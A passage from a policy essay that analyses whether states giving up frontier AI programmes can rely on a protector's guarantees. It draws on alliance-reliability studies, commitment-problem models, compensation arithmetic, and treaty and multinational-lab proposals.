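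This calculation treats a protector like an insurance company, but states have rarely behaved that way. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States had no treaty with South Korea, whose economy was about 1 per cent the size of America's. Five months earlier, Secretary of State Dean Acheson had described an American defence line in Asia that left Korea out. Yet American troops were fighting there within two weeks of the invasion. Washington cared about communist expansion, Japan's safety and its own reputation, which GDP figures don't measure.

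Falling behind economically might slightly protect the forgoing state. Conquering it would enlarge the rival's economy by half at the starting point, but by only 11 per cent after the rival has grown at 10 per cent a year for twenty years. This may make conquest less attractive to a rival that wants output, but not to one that wants a harbour, a chip factory or territory it considers its own. It also weakens one of the protector's reasons for resisting, since losing the state would no longer tip the balance against the protector.

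The usual answer to the problem of the shrinking stake is that a protector might fight for a country of little economic value to keep its other allies' trust. *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* (Henry 2022), a history of American alliances in Asia from 1949 to 1969, argues that abandoning one ally would not inevitably damage the other alliances, since those allies may have their own view of whether the fight was sensible. If Henry is right, a forgoing state can't assume that its protector will have to defend it to keep other allies' trust.

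### What the weaker side pays

*Alliances and Asymmetry* (Morrow, 1991) offers a different account of why a strong state would protect a weak one, in which the two sides trade different goods. The weak state gets security and gives up some autonomy, meaning its freedom to set its own policies. It might host bases, vote with its protector at the United Nations or accept the protector's views on trade. *Asymmetric Alliance Treaties* (Turney, 2017) similarly describes the stronger side as extending the reach of its foreign policy.

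On this view, it hardly matters that the army and economy of the state forgoing AI growth are becoming negligible, because they were never the reason for the protector's guarantee. The protector values assets such as a good harbour, which remains just as useful when the country around it becomes relatively poor.

The AI bargain fits Morrow's model unusually well, since the forgoing state gives up building frontier AI in exchange for protection. But this concession can lose its value in a way that a harbour doesn't, because it matters to the protector only while the state could still start a programme of its own. If the state falls too far behind ever to start one, the protector will get the same abstention without offering anything in return. The state may then have to offer something else, perhaps bases or obedience, for protection it thought it had already secured.

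A state's agreement to forgo dangerous AI systems could also become more valuable to the protector. If the cost of building such a system falls faster than the forgoing state's relative income, more countries will be able to afford one, and the protector will have more reason to compensate them for not building it. The cost of leading-edge models has been rising, but the cost of matching last year's models has fallen steeply. A bargain that covers only frontier models may therefore become less valuable to the protector, while a broader one becomes more valuable.

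A weaker ally that contributes more to its own defence doesn't necessarily regain autonomy. Japan has raised its military spending and taken on more tasks in its alliance with the United States, but it has also kept making concessions to American wishes. In Morrow's trade, the weaker state gives up more autonomy for protection when it is in more danger.

Studies of how long alliances between major and minor powers last have given mixed results. Morrow found that they outlast alliances between equals, but D. Scott Bennett could not confirm this in 1997. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied how alliances end rather than how long they last, and found that the risk of a member breaking a pact was 59 per cent lower when the pact was between one major and one minor power. This is the best statistical evidence for Morrow's idea, and it is reassuring for a small state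 with a large protector.

### What happens after power shifts

Leeds and Savun's study also tests the claim at the centre of this section, that a change in relative power endangers an alliance. It follows 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989. Of these:

- 105 ended when a member violated or abandoned the agreement
- 75 ended when the members negotiated a different one
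- 47 ran to their scheduled end
- 33 ended because a member lost its independence

The other 44 alliances were still in force in 2001 or had been replaced by a new pact with the same obligations. Those that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average, well short of what a state would want in return for a permanent sacrifice.

For each year, Leeds and Savun took each member's share of world power from a standard index of military, industrial and population figures. They recorded a change once either member's share had risen or fallen by more than 10 per cent from its level at signing. After such a change, the risk that the alliance would end early was 88 per cent higher. If an alliance ordinarily had a 4 per cent chance of ending early each year, that chance would rise to 7.5 per cent, and its chance of lasting twenty years would fall from 44 per cent to 21 per cent.

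The test counts a change in either direction, because a weaker ally is less useful and a stronger one may decide that it no longer needs help. In the case where both big economies grow by 10 per cent, all three states would soon count as changed. Even a state whose share fell by 3 per cent a year would cross the 10 per cent threshold within four years.

That low threshold limits what a forgoing state can learn from the finding. Leeds and Savun got similar results with thresholds from 5 to 30 per cent, but they did not estimate how the risk grows with the size of the shift, and nothing in their data resembles a gap of a hundred to one. Also, 75 of the 180 alliances that ended early did so because the members agreed on new terms. Renegotiation might leave the forgoing state with less than it was promised, but that is much less serious than being abandoned during an invasion.

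Several of their other results bear on the bargain:

| Feature of the alliance | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|
| A member changed its political institutions | 53% higher risk of ending early |
| A member faced much less outside threat | 62% higher risk of ending early |
| A member formed a new alliance elsewhere | 226% higher risk of ending early |
| The members were democracies | 55% lower risk of violation |
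| The agreement also covered non-military matters | 62% lower risk of violation |

The result on outside threat is encouraging, because a rival that grows and arms gives the allies more reason to stay together. It is also the weakest result, since it is statistically significant only with some definitions of a fall in threat. Leeds and Savun themselves distrust the 226 per cent figure, since some states look for a new ally because they already want to leave the old one.

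The draft of *Terminating Alliances* predicted that close military cooperation in peacetime would make violations rarer, but found that it made them more common. It also predicted that ratified treaties would be less likely to be violated than informal agreements, and found no difference. A forgoing state shouldn't assume that a ratified treaty or a shared headquarters makes a guarantee secure. The published article, which appeared in 2007, reaches the same main conclusion as the draft about changes in power.

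Johnson and Joiner (2021) argue in *Power changes, alliance credibility, and extended deterrence* that adversaries can see when allies' power has changed since the alliance formed, and are more likely to challenge an alliance that looks vulnerable as a result. Growth figures are public, so a rival planning an attack in year 15 could look up how far the forgoing state had fallen behind. A weaker guarantee may then fail to stop some attacks and invite others that would not otherwise have happened.

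### How often states keep their promises

The first statistical studies of whether allies join each other's wars, from the 1980s, found that they did so about a quarter of the time. These studies counted any state that stayed out of its ally's war as unreliable, even if it had promised only to consult or to remain neutral. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds used records of what each treaty required and found that states kept their commitments about 75 per cent of the time. To explain the broken commitments, she looked at what had changed since the states signed and at how little some of them would suffer for breaking their word.

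Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the records to 2003 and found that only 50 per cent of commitments were fulfilled. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, reports that their figure for defence pacts is lower, at 41 per cent over the whole period. The rate fell from about 61 per cent before 1945 (36 of 59 cases) to about 14 per cent since (6 of 43).

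Storm, writing for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives several reasons to doubt that promises of defence have been nearly worthless since 1945, as the data suggest at face value. The most important is that the data include an alliance only when a war has tested it. A guarantee that deters an attack is never counted, so the alliances in the data are disproportionately those that attackers did not believe in.

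An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 100 guarantees, of which 90 are strong and ten are weak. The strong ones have a 95 per cent chance of the protector fighting, and rivals attack 2 per cent of the states they cover. The weak ones have a 20 per cent chance, and rivals attack half of the states they cover. On average there are 6.8 attacks, and the protector keeps its promise in 2.7 of them. A scholar would report that states honour 40 per cent of guarantees, although the average guarantee is 87.5 per cent reliable.

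Only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced such a test, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period. The count leaves out attacks by non-state groups, so it omits those of 11 September 2001, the only time NATO has invoked its promise of collective defence.

Storm finds five cases in these data, and the United States kept its promise in none of them. The details make that record less damning than it sounds. Two of the cases are the crises of 1954 and 1958 over islands held by Taiwan, and a third is Pakistan's war with India in 1971. The other two both come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, in which the United States had promised to defend both sides and could not have fought for either without fighting the other.

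In 1958 the United States sent aircraft carriers to the area and escorted Taiwan's supply ships, and China did not take the islands. This is still recorded in the data as a broken promise, because an ally counts as keeping its word only if it joins the war with at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. Successful support below that level therefore counts as failure, though a forgoing state would presumably welcome it.

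In newer estimates, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*) find that members kept about two thirds of the alliances tested by war over two hundred years and violated the rest. Reliability is still lower after the Second World War, particularly for alliances with many members, but a small number of closely related cases account for this. Two thirds is probably the best single figure to start from, but the selection effect makes it too low for a strong guarantee, and it doesn't account for a partner that has become a hundred times richer since it signed.

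The wording of a guarantee also matters. Most American defence treaties with single countries oblige each side to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", but don't specify when, how or with what forces. President Eisenhower, whose administration signed many of the country's postwar defence treaties, wanted to avoid commitments that limited his choices. A protector whose interest has faded over twenty years could comply with the wording of such a treaty by sending only ammunition.

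### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In December 1994 Ukraine signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, Britain and the United States as part of its decision to give up the warheads. The other three countries promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek UN Security Council action if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

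Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine's experience is now the standard warning to states considering giving up a source of power in exchange for a written promise.

The memorandum contains no promise to defend Ukraine. American officials spoke of "assurances" instead of "guarantees" because they did not want to commit the United States to fight, though the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word closer to "guarantee". Russia broke its word, but Britain and the United States never said they would send troops, and they eventually sent a great deal of money and weapons. In the formula, h was low on the day of signing, so the case can't show that a strong guarantee decays.

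Ukraine's case shows how the underlying danger can grow after a deal. At market exchange rates, Russia's economy was roughly seven or eight times the size of Ukraine's in 1994 and about twelve times by 2013. The bigger change was political. The Russian government wanted Western help in 1994 but was prepared to defy the West in 2014. Ukraine had sent the last of its nuclear warheads to Russia in 1996 and could not take them back. A state that gives up an AI programme may find it nearly as hard to recover its lost engineers, chips and years of practice.

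### Doubts about American promises in 2025 and 2026

Allied governments still expressed strong confidence in the United States in 2023. In that year's Washington Declaration, South Korea professed "full confidence" in American extended deterrence (NDU Press, 2024). Official statements like this are weak evidence of actual confidence, because an ally that doubts its protector has a strong reason to hide those doubts from the rival.

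Allies' spending is more informative. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, President Biden pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* notes that Poland nevertheless raised its military budget by 60 per cent and asked to host American nuclear weapons, while Latvia brought back conscription. These countries may have believed Biden and wanted more protection because q had risen for all of them, but they evidently didn't think his pledge was enough.

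Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 made doubts about America's willingness to defend its allies much more open. According to *Is Trump's America a Reliable Ally?*, his administration demanded higher defence spending from NATO members and questioned whether it would defend those that spent too little. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* also mentions talk of annexing Greenland, a NATO ally's territory, and of grand bargains with Russia and China over Ukraine and Taiwan. It traces earlier doubts to Trump's first term and to Biden's withdrawal from Afghanistan without consulting partners.

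Some European allies started looking for a second source of protection. In March 2025 President Macron opened a debate about extending France's nuclear deterrent to other European countries, and in July Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces.

Yet most allies have stayed close to Washington. The Strategist argues that America's core allies are not building ties with other powers as a hedge against the United States letting them down. Japan, South Korea and Australia all signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. They may trust the United States more than the headlines suggest, or they may think a doubtful American guarantee is better than any other they could get.

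These doubts arose while the United States led the world in AI and its economy was growing faster than those of most of its allies, so they are about its willingness to defend allies rather than its ability. An American election could damage a guarantee in a day as much as a rival's faster growth would over many years.

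## Whether the terms of the bargain can keep its value

A protector can promise almost anything when another state gives up frontier AI, but it has to keep the promise years later, when it may be far stronger and the other state may have nothing left to withhold. Proposed remedies range from cash payments to limits on the protector, and those that burden the protector least tend to be the easiest for it to take back.

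### Why a rising power's promises can fail

War destroys things, so there should always be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states fight anyway. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* sorts the main explanations into two groups. In the first, one side knows something the other doesn't. In the second, known as the commitment problem, at least one side can't rely on the other's promises.

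*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how a commitment problem arises when power is about to shift. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong has to buy off its opponent, partly with promises about the future. But it will want to break those promises once it is strong. The opponent foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 unit a year. Each values next year's unit at 0.9 of this year's, so owning the territory forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A war settles ownership for good and reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a year, or 1 in total after discounting. The rising state has a 0.3 chance of winning a war fought this year and a 0.8 chance of winning one fought later.

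1. If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.
2. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole unit, worth 1.
3. From next year, the rising state could expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 from a war. It will accept nothing less, which leaves the declining state at most 3.
4. That 3 is worth 2.7 today, so waiting brings the declining state at most 3.7.

The declining state therefore fights. The rising state would gladly promise it more than 3, since a war now would leave the rising state with only 2, but nothing would make it keep that promise. If its chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.35, waiting could bring the declining state 7.75, and it would have no reason to fight. More generally, the bargain fails if

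δ × p2 − p1 > (1 + δ) × c

where p1 and p2 are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the discount factor (0.9 here) and c is each side's yearly cost of war. With these numbers, the bargain fails once the later chance is above about 0.54.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the rise from 0.3 to 0.8 took ten equal yearly steps, waiting could be worth about 7.3 to the declining state, and peace would hold. At the growth gaps most economists forecast, power shifts slowly enough for each year's concessions to keep up. Explosive growth could complete the shift within a year or two.

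Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a great power losing the AI race would attack the leader. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, an attack might not destroy the other's AI programme, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. They add that a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself.

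### When the alternative is refusing to sign

A small state can't attack its protector to stop it from growing, but it can refuse the bargain and keep its own AI programme. The same calculation applies to refusing the bargain as to going to war.

Say the programme would be worth 1 unit a year to the state, or 10 in total at the same discount factor. The protector offers 1.2 a year forever, worth 12. A year after signing, the state has sold its chips and its engineers have moved abroad, so leaving the bargain would now bring it only 0.4 a year. The protector can work this out and has little reason to keep paying 1.2. If it cuts the payment to 0.4, the total value of signing is 1.2 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.8, less than half the value of refusing.

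A larger first payment could solve this. The state would need 6.4 units in the first year, since the remaining years are worth only 3.6. It could also keep more of its ability to restart. If leaving the bargain would still bring it 0.9 units a year, a first payment of 1.9 is enough. A state that can restart easily therefore doesn't need to trust its protector very much.

A protector can pay twenty years of compensation in advance, but it can't fight in 2027 a war that might come in 2046. It can provide some protection early, such as air defences or a garrison, and these are harder to take back than a treaty commitment.

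Refusing also settles less than a war does in the model. A state that refuses this year can sign next year, perhaps on worse terms, and it may fall behind anyway if its own programme fails. (War may settle less than the model assumes, too. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that existing versions of the commitment problem failed a test set by the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who thought a theory of war should also explain peace.)

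For a state that could never have afforded a frontier programme, even unreliable compensation may be an improvement. The commitment problem is worst for countries such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, which have something real to give up and whose abstention is most valuable to the protector.

### Bargaining over power itself

The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux asked in *Bargaining over Power* (2011) why a state doesn't agree to become less strong if its future strength frightens its opponent into war.

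In the example, the rising state could agree to hold its chance of winning at 0.54. The declining state would then get 6 whether it waited or fought, and the rising state would get 4 instead of the 2 it would get from a war. States make such deals when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. In Chadefaux's model, shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power. Such wars occur only when something makes those negotiations impossible or not worthwhile, and he suggests third parties, domestic politics and sources of power that are hard to separate from other things as possible causes.

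Limiting AI raises all of these difficulties. A protector that slows down to reassure the forgoing state also loses ground to the rival. The protector's AI companies will lobby against the limit. The chips used to design missiles can also be used to design drugs, so limiting one use also limits the other.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that states with very unequal economies can still fix a military ratio. Five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships and other large warships. For three of them, the table compares the total tonnage of these ships that the treaty allowed with the size of their economies in 1920, as estimated by Angus Maddison.

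| Country | Tonnage allowed | Fleet relative to America's | Economy relative to America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% | 36% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 16% |

The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress had little appetite for paying for it. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage. It settled for 60 after the Americans and British agreed not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the western Pacific. (American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that it could go down to 60.)

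The Washington Naval Treaty held for almost fifteen years without any transfer of income from the richer states to the poorer ones, because it limited the warships they could build and not their economic growth. But the states began competing in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't restrict. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, the limits ended in 1936, and Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in 1941.

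Battleships suited this kind of agreement unusually well because they took years to build and were almost impossible to hide. Each side could count the other's fleet and respond to cheating in time. A large data centre has some of these qualities, but an improved algorithm has none. A forgoing state would do better to ask for limits on things it can count, such as interceptors, warships or big computing sites, than for a promise that its protector won't become too capable.

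### What full compensation would cost

A protector that won't limit its own growth could share the proceeds. Take the earlier case in which the protector starts with a GDP of 10 and grows at 10 per cent a year, while the forgoing state starts with 1 and grows at 2 per cent. If P and F are their GDPs in a later year, the transfer T that restores the original ratio satisfies

(P − T) / (F + T) = 10

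so T = (P − 10F) / 11.

| Year | Transfer as a share of the protector's GDP | Transfer as a multiple of the recipient's own GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 6.2% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 7.1% | 3.2 |

For comparison, the OECD's donor countries gave 0.33 per cent of their combined national income in official aid in 2024, before the large cuts of 2025, and the United States gave 0.22 per cent. The Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, cost a little over 1 per cent of American GDP a year and ended after about four years. The transfer in year 20 would be more than twenty times the donors' current rate, and most of the likely recipients are already rich, so no parliament is going to vote for it.

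Even if one did, about three quarters of the recipient's income would come from the protector by year 20. The recipient's government could then hardly refuse its protector anything, so it would lose the independence the payment was meant to preserve.

With only one recipient, the cost to the protector can't exceed one eleventh of its GDP, or about 9 per cent, however fast the protector grows. If the protector grows at 30 per cent a year and the recipient at 3 per cent, the transfer in year 20 would be 9.0 per cent of the protector's GDP and 95 times the recipient's. The number of recipients matters more. In the main case, keeping ten identical states at their original ratio to the protector would cost it 39 per cent of its GDP in year 20. A protector might manage this for one favourite ally, but not for a whole alliance.

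A smaller growth gap requires a smaller transfer, but at 5 per cent growth against 2, the transfer in year 20 is still 4 per cent of the protector's GDP. In the IMF's high case, where a rich state that has full access to AI gains nearly as much as the builder, the transfer needed to restore the ratio after ten years is only 0.06 per cent.

A protector can also compensate for the military effect alone. In one of the earlier growth cases, the rival starts with a GDP of 2 and also grows at 10 per cent a year. If the rival and the forgoing state each spend 3 per cent of GDP on their forces, the rival spends twice as much at the start and nine times as much in year 20. The protector could bring the ratio back to two to one by giving the forgoing state weapons worth 0.23 per cent of the protector's GDP. Congress approved a similar share for Ukraine between 2022 and 2024, about $175 billion in total,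 or roughly 0.2 per cent of US GDP a year. So while equal growth is unaffordable, the protector could afford to preserve the forgoing state's share of military spending, at least until the rival spent a larger share of its GDP on its forces.

### Money, access and ownership

Benefit-sharing gives a state that forgoes its own AI programme something useful without much changing its power relative to the protector. Power-sharing makes the state stronger relative to the protector, for example by giving it offensive weapons, a copy of the protector's best model or a veto over how the protector uses its AI. The two overlap, since a large enough irrevocable payment also gives the state power. A state that gives up a serious AI programme will probably want some power in return, because benefits alone leave it dependent on whoever provides them.

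GovAI divides the options into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the financial proceeds. It warns that such benefits may be redundant if the market would have spread them anyway. If a state could have rented the protector's models as an ordinary customer, permission to rent them is no compensation. The protector would have to offer something customers don't get, such as guaranteed service during a crisis or models it doesn't sell.

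A copy of a model on the forgoing state's own machines would be safer from a cut-off than rented access, but it would go out of date and might be easier to steal from a small country's data centre than from the model's maker. Escrow might be a compromise, with a third country holding an encrypted copy and releasing it if the protector cut off access without an agreed reason. In a dispute, the forgoing state would then lose the next model but keep the current one.

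GovAI also warns that powerful states may use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. This is a defect for a government that wants self-determination, but it may be part of the appeal for a protector with geopolitical aims. Both sides could therefore agree to the same wording on access while hoping for opposite results.

Financial transfers raise a similar question about who controls the payments. A yearly share of AI revenue depends on the protector's continued cooperation, which its next legislature could end. Ownership shares are better because they pay dividends without a new vote, and their value rises with the companies. Norway shows that a small country can benefit substantially from foreign growth through share ownership. Its national oil fund holds about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares and is worth roughly four times the country's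 annual GDP.

To keep up completely, the forgoing state would need to own much more. If capital earns 30 per cent of income in the protector's economy, a transfer of 7.1 per cent of GDP is nearly a quarter of capital income. If AI replaced most workers and capital's share rose to 80 per cent, about 9 per cent of capital income would be enough. The forgoing state would therefore need a smaller fraction of the protector's companies if AI replaced most workers, which is also when it would need the shares most.

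But shares held abroad are safe only while the host country's courts enforce the owner's rights. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. A loyal ally has less to fear than Russia, which had started a war, but a state that relies on one foreign country for its defence, AI and savings is heavily exposed to that country's decisions. Spreading the shares across several countries would help, although most of the leading AI companies are in two.

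### A say in decisions

A forgoing state might ask for a vote on how the protector develops and uses AI. The wording of such a promise needs careful reading, because many arrangements that include a state in discussions give it no power over the decisions.

The draft treaty introduced earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a useful test because it contains specific clauses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, published it in 2025. Its Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The council could add members and invite other states to its debates. Those states could recommend amendments, which the council would have to consider but could reject.

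The inspection rules would favour the United States and China. Any party could request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus. Under the current draft, either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. The treaty's technical body would give everything it learned to those two governments, which would also run their own checks. Other parties would depend heavily on them for information.

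MIRI argues that this matches reality, because no agreement on AI can work without the two leading powers. That is probably true, but a forgoing state would still give up a programme and get neither a vote nor an independent way to check whether its protector was complying. It should at least ask for its own inspectors, or for a rule that the inspected country can't vote on the inspection.

The draft's notes on withdrawal contain more promising ideas. The United States and China could build switches into each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Chips could need regular licences from several countries to keep running. Or the parties could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The last idea could be applied to the protection bargain by having the protector build some of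 its largest data centres in the forgoing state. The protector would then lose them if it abandoned that state to an invader. MIRI left these measures out of its main text, and a great power would understandably resist giving its allies the power to disable its AI infrastructure.

Some countries already have similar leverage without a treaty. A later MIRI post on states that stay outside the agreement lists chokepoints in the chip supply chain, including the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for this memory. If South Korea gave up frontier AI but kept making it, the country would still have something its protector needed. If the bargain also required such a country to move its factories abroad, the country would lose its best means of enforcement.

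### Small steps and a way back

The commitment problem is easier to solve when each side risks only a little at a time. Suppose a state gives up its AI programme in ten equal yearly stages and the protector pays for each stage in advance. If the protector stops paying after the third stage, the state still has seven tenths of its programme and has been paid for the three tenths it gave up. If the state cheats, the protector loses only one stage's payment.

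Carrying out the bargain in stages works best while AI advances slowly. If the protector's AI improves dramatically between two stages, the remaining seven tenths may be worth almost nothing by the time the state wants it back. And if the protector gained a decisive military advantage, it could break the whole agreement without consequences, so payments, courts and a good reputation would no longer enforce it. Small steps can build trust before that point, but they can't ensure that the trust lasts beyond it.

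Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement shows that keeping the ability to restart a program can be both useful and dangerous. Iran took about two thirds of its centrifuges out of service but stored most of them instead of destroying them. When the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to weapons grade than before the deal. Its ability to restart had given it real leverage against a broken promise. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. An ally has less reason to fear being bombed by its protector, but a rival might see the ally's restart plans as a reason to attack early.

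The draft treaty is designed to remove this option. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and first hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. MIRI wants these restrictions because it thinks one dangerous system anywhere could kill everyone. Anyone who shares that fear has good reason to want them too, but they also remove the forgoing state's main protection against a protector that stops compensating it. A treaty can't make breakout very slow and also give members a quick way to restart. The slower it makes breakout, the more compensation it must provide early.

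A restart option also loses value on its own. If the cost of leading-edge AI keeps growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, as in the estimate quoted earlier, catching up after five years will cost between 32 and 525 times as much. Besides stored chips, the state would need researchers who had kept working, perhaps on models somewhat behind the frontier. It would also need reliable electricity and a supplier willing to sell it new chips, and that supplier may well be the protector.

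If a protector pays states to give up AI programmes, it also gives states without programmes a reason to start them. Basing payments on capacity at a past date would discourage this, but it would also penalise countries that had held back voluntarily.

### Reviews and automatic adjustments

A review clause lets the parties change the terms as circumstances change. Under the draft treaty, they would hold a review conference every three years. In the main compensation case, the protector's economy would go from 10 to 12.5 times the size of the forgoing state's before the first review, and the two sides would have time to respond. At growth rates of 30 and 3 per cent, it would reach 20 times the size in the same period.

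The main weakness of these reviews is that the forgoing state has less to bargain with at each one than at the last, and its protector could use the meeting to reduce the payments. The state should therefore prefer a formula to a negotiation. For example, the treaty could require arms deliveries to rise whenever the rival's military spending passes a set multiple of the state's own, or allow the state to resume research if the protector misses two payments. The protector could still break such a rule, but everyone would see that it had done so.

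GDP would be a poor trigger by itself. Statistical offices publish it late and revise it for years, and it would miss a sudden jump in cyberweapons. Limits on computing power also have a problem, because they go out of date. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, ten years from now a training run at the draft's limit of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would take about 59,000 times as much computing to train today. A state that had given up everything above the limit might then have given up very little, and the protector might stop keeping its side of the bargain. MIRI proposes banning the research behind this progress as well, which is a much bigger demand on everyone.

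### Limits that bind the protector and the rival

If the leaders also stop, much of what drives the growth gap would go away. The draft treaty would set the same training limit for every party, including the United States and China, at a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. States could keep using existing AI, and the treaty's possible rewards for joining include security and access to AI infrastructure. MIRI also suggests that rich members help poorer ones with their costs, and that members ban imports of AI services from countries that don't join.

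A treaty that set the same rules for all its parties would still leave them in unequal positions. If training stopped tomorrow, the United States, with about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, could still run far more copies of today's models than anyone else. The forgoing state should therefore expect such a treaty to make the gap smaller and less likely to grow explosively, but not to close it. It should also care more about the limit on its rival than the limit on its protector, because a treaty that held back only the protector would leave the forgoing state worse defended.

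It is doubtful that anyone could enforce the limit. Rendall and colleagues ask whether inspectors could verify compliance and whether governments would tolerate the necessary intrusion. They think better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, and that steering AI towards defensive uses may be more practical than capping it. MIRI accepts part of this criticism. It says its plan would probably work if governments adopted it now, but that delay makes the plan less effective and the political will doesn't exist yet.

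Official diplomacy is far behind these proposals. MIRI imagines countries moving towards a treaty in stages. The first includes a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders against certain uses of AI, building on their 2024 agreement to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Notification of large training runs comes next, followed by binding limits. The understanding at the November 2026 summit, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, belongs in the first stage and doesn't slow either country's progress in AI.

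Public positions don't suggest that the chances of an agreement on AI will rise quickly. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite reports from September 2026 in which he played down calls for a slowdown. They also list new proposals from outside government, including a plan from the AI Futures Project and William MacAskill's call for a global convention on the intelligence explosion. But they argue that China isn't obviously racing towards superintelligence, and that Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there under certain conditions doesn't look like what a government in an all-out race would do. There may be more room for an agreement than the slogans imply, but a forgoing state can't count on one when it signs the bargain.

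### Building together instead

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that medium-sized AI powers build frontier models together instead of giving them up. It describes the alternatives as dependency, in which a state uses American or Chinese AI and risks being cut off, and weakness, in which it limits its use of AI and falls behind. The protection bargain could easily leave a state with some dependency and some weakness.

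Training a model costs the same however many countries use it afterwards, so ten partners can each pay a tenth. The blueprint projects that the most expensive training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the largest computing cluster $20.6 billion. Each of the ten would pay about $0.7 billion for the training run and $2.1 billion for the cluster. Members would share licences, perhaps in proportion to their contributions, as the members of the CERN physics laboratory share its costs.

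The projections may be far too low. They put the cost of a training run in 2026 at $1.1 billion, whereas the head of Anthropic had predicted $5 billion to $10 billion. A serious programme also needs many experiments and failed runs. In October 2025 the United States had nearly fourteen times as much AI computing power as the rest of the G7 combined. Europe plans five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each, but most of the chips would come from American companies, so the United States could still slow the project down. The blueprint makes a stronger case about talent, though its best statistic is inflated. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who moved to California years ago and may want to stay.

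Even an imperfect partnership would change the protection bargain. In the earlier example, refusing to sign was worth 10 because the state could build alone. For a state that can't build alone, refusing may be worth close to nothing, so it has to take what the protector offers. A credible partnership gives that state a better alternative, so the protector must offer better terms. The partnership could have this effect before it trained any models, provided the protector believed that the members would go ahead.

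The two ideas could also be combined. States could give up their national programmes and keep one shared laboratory behind the frontier, open to the protector's inspectors and ready to expand if the protector broke its word. The protector would have one possible competitor to watch instead of ten, and each member would keep a share in a working programme. The members would have to agree in advance on what counts as a broken promise and who may order the expansion, because if ten governments had to approve it during a crisis, it might never happen.
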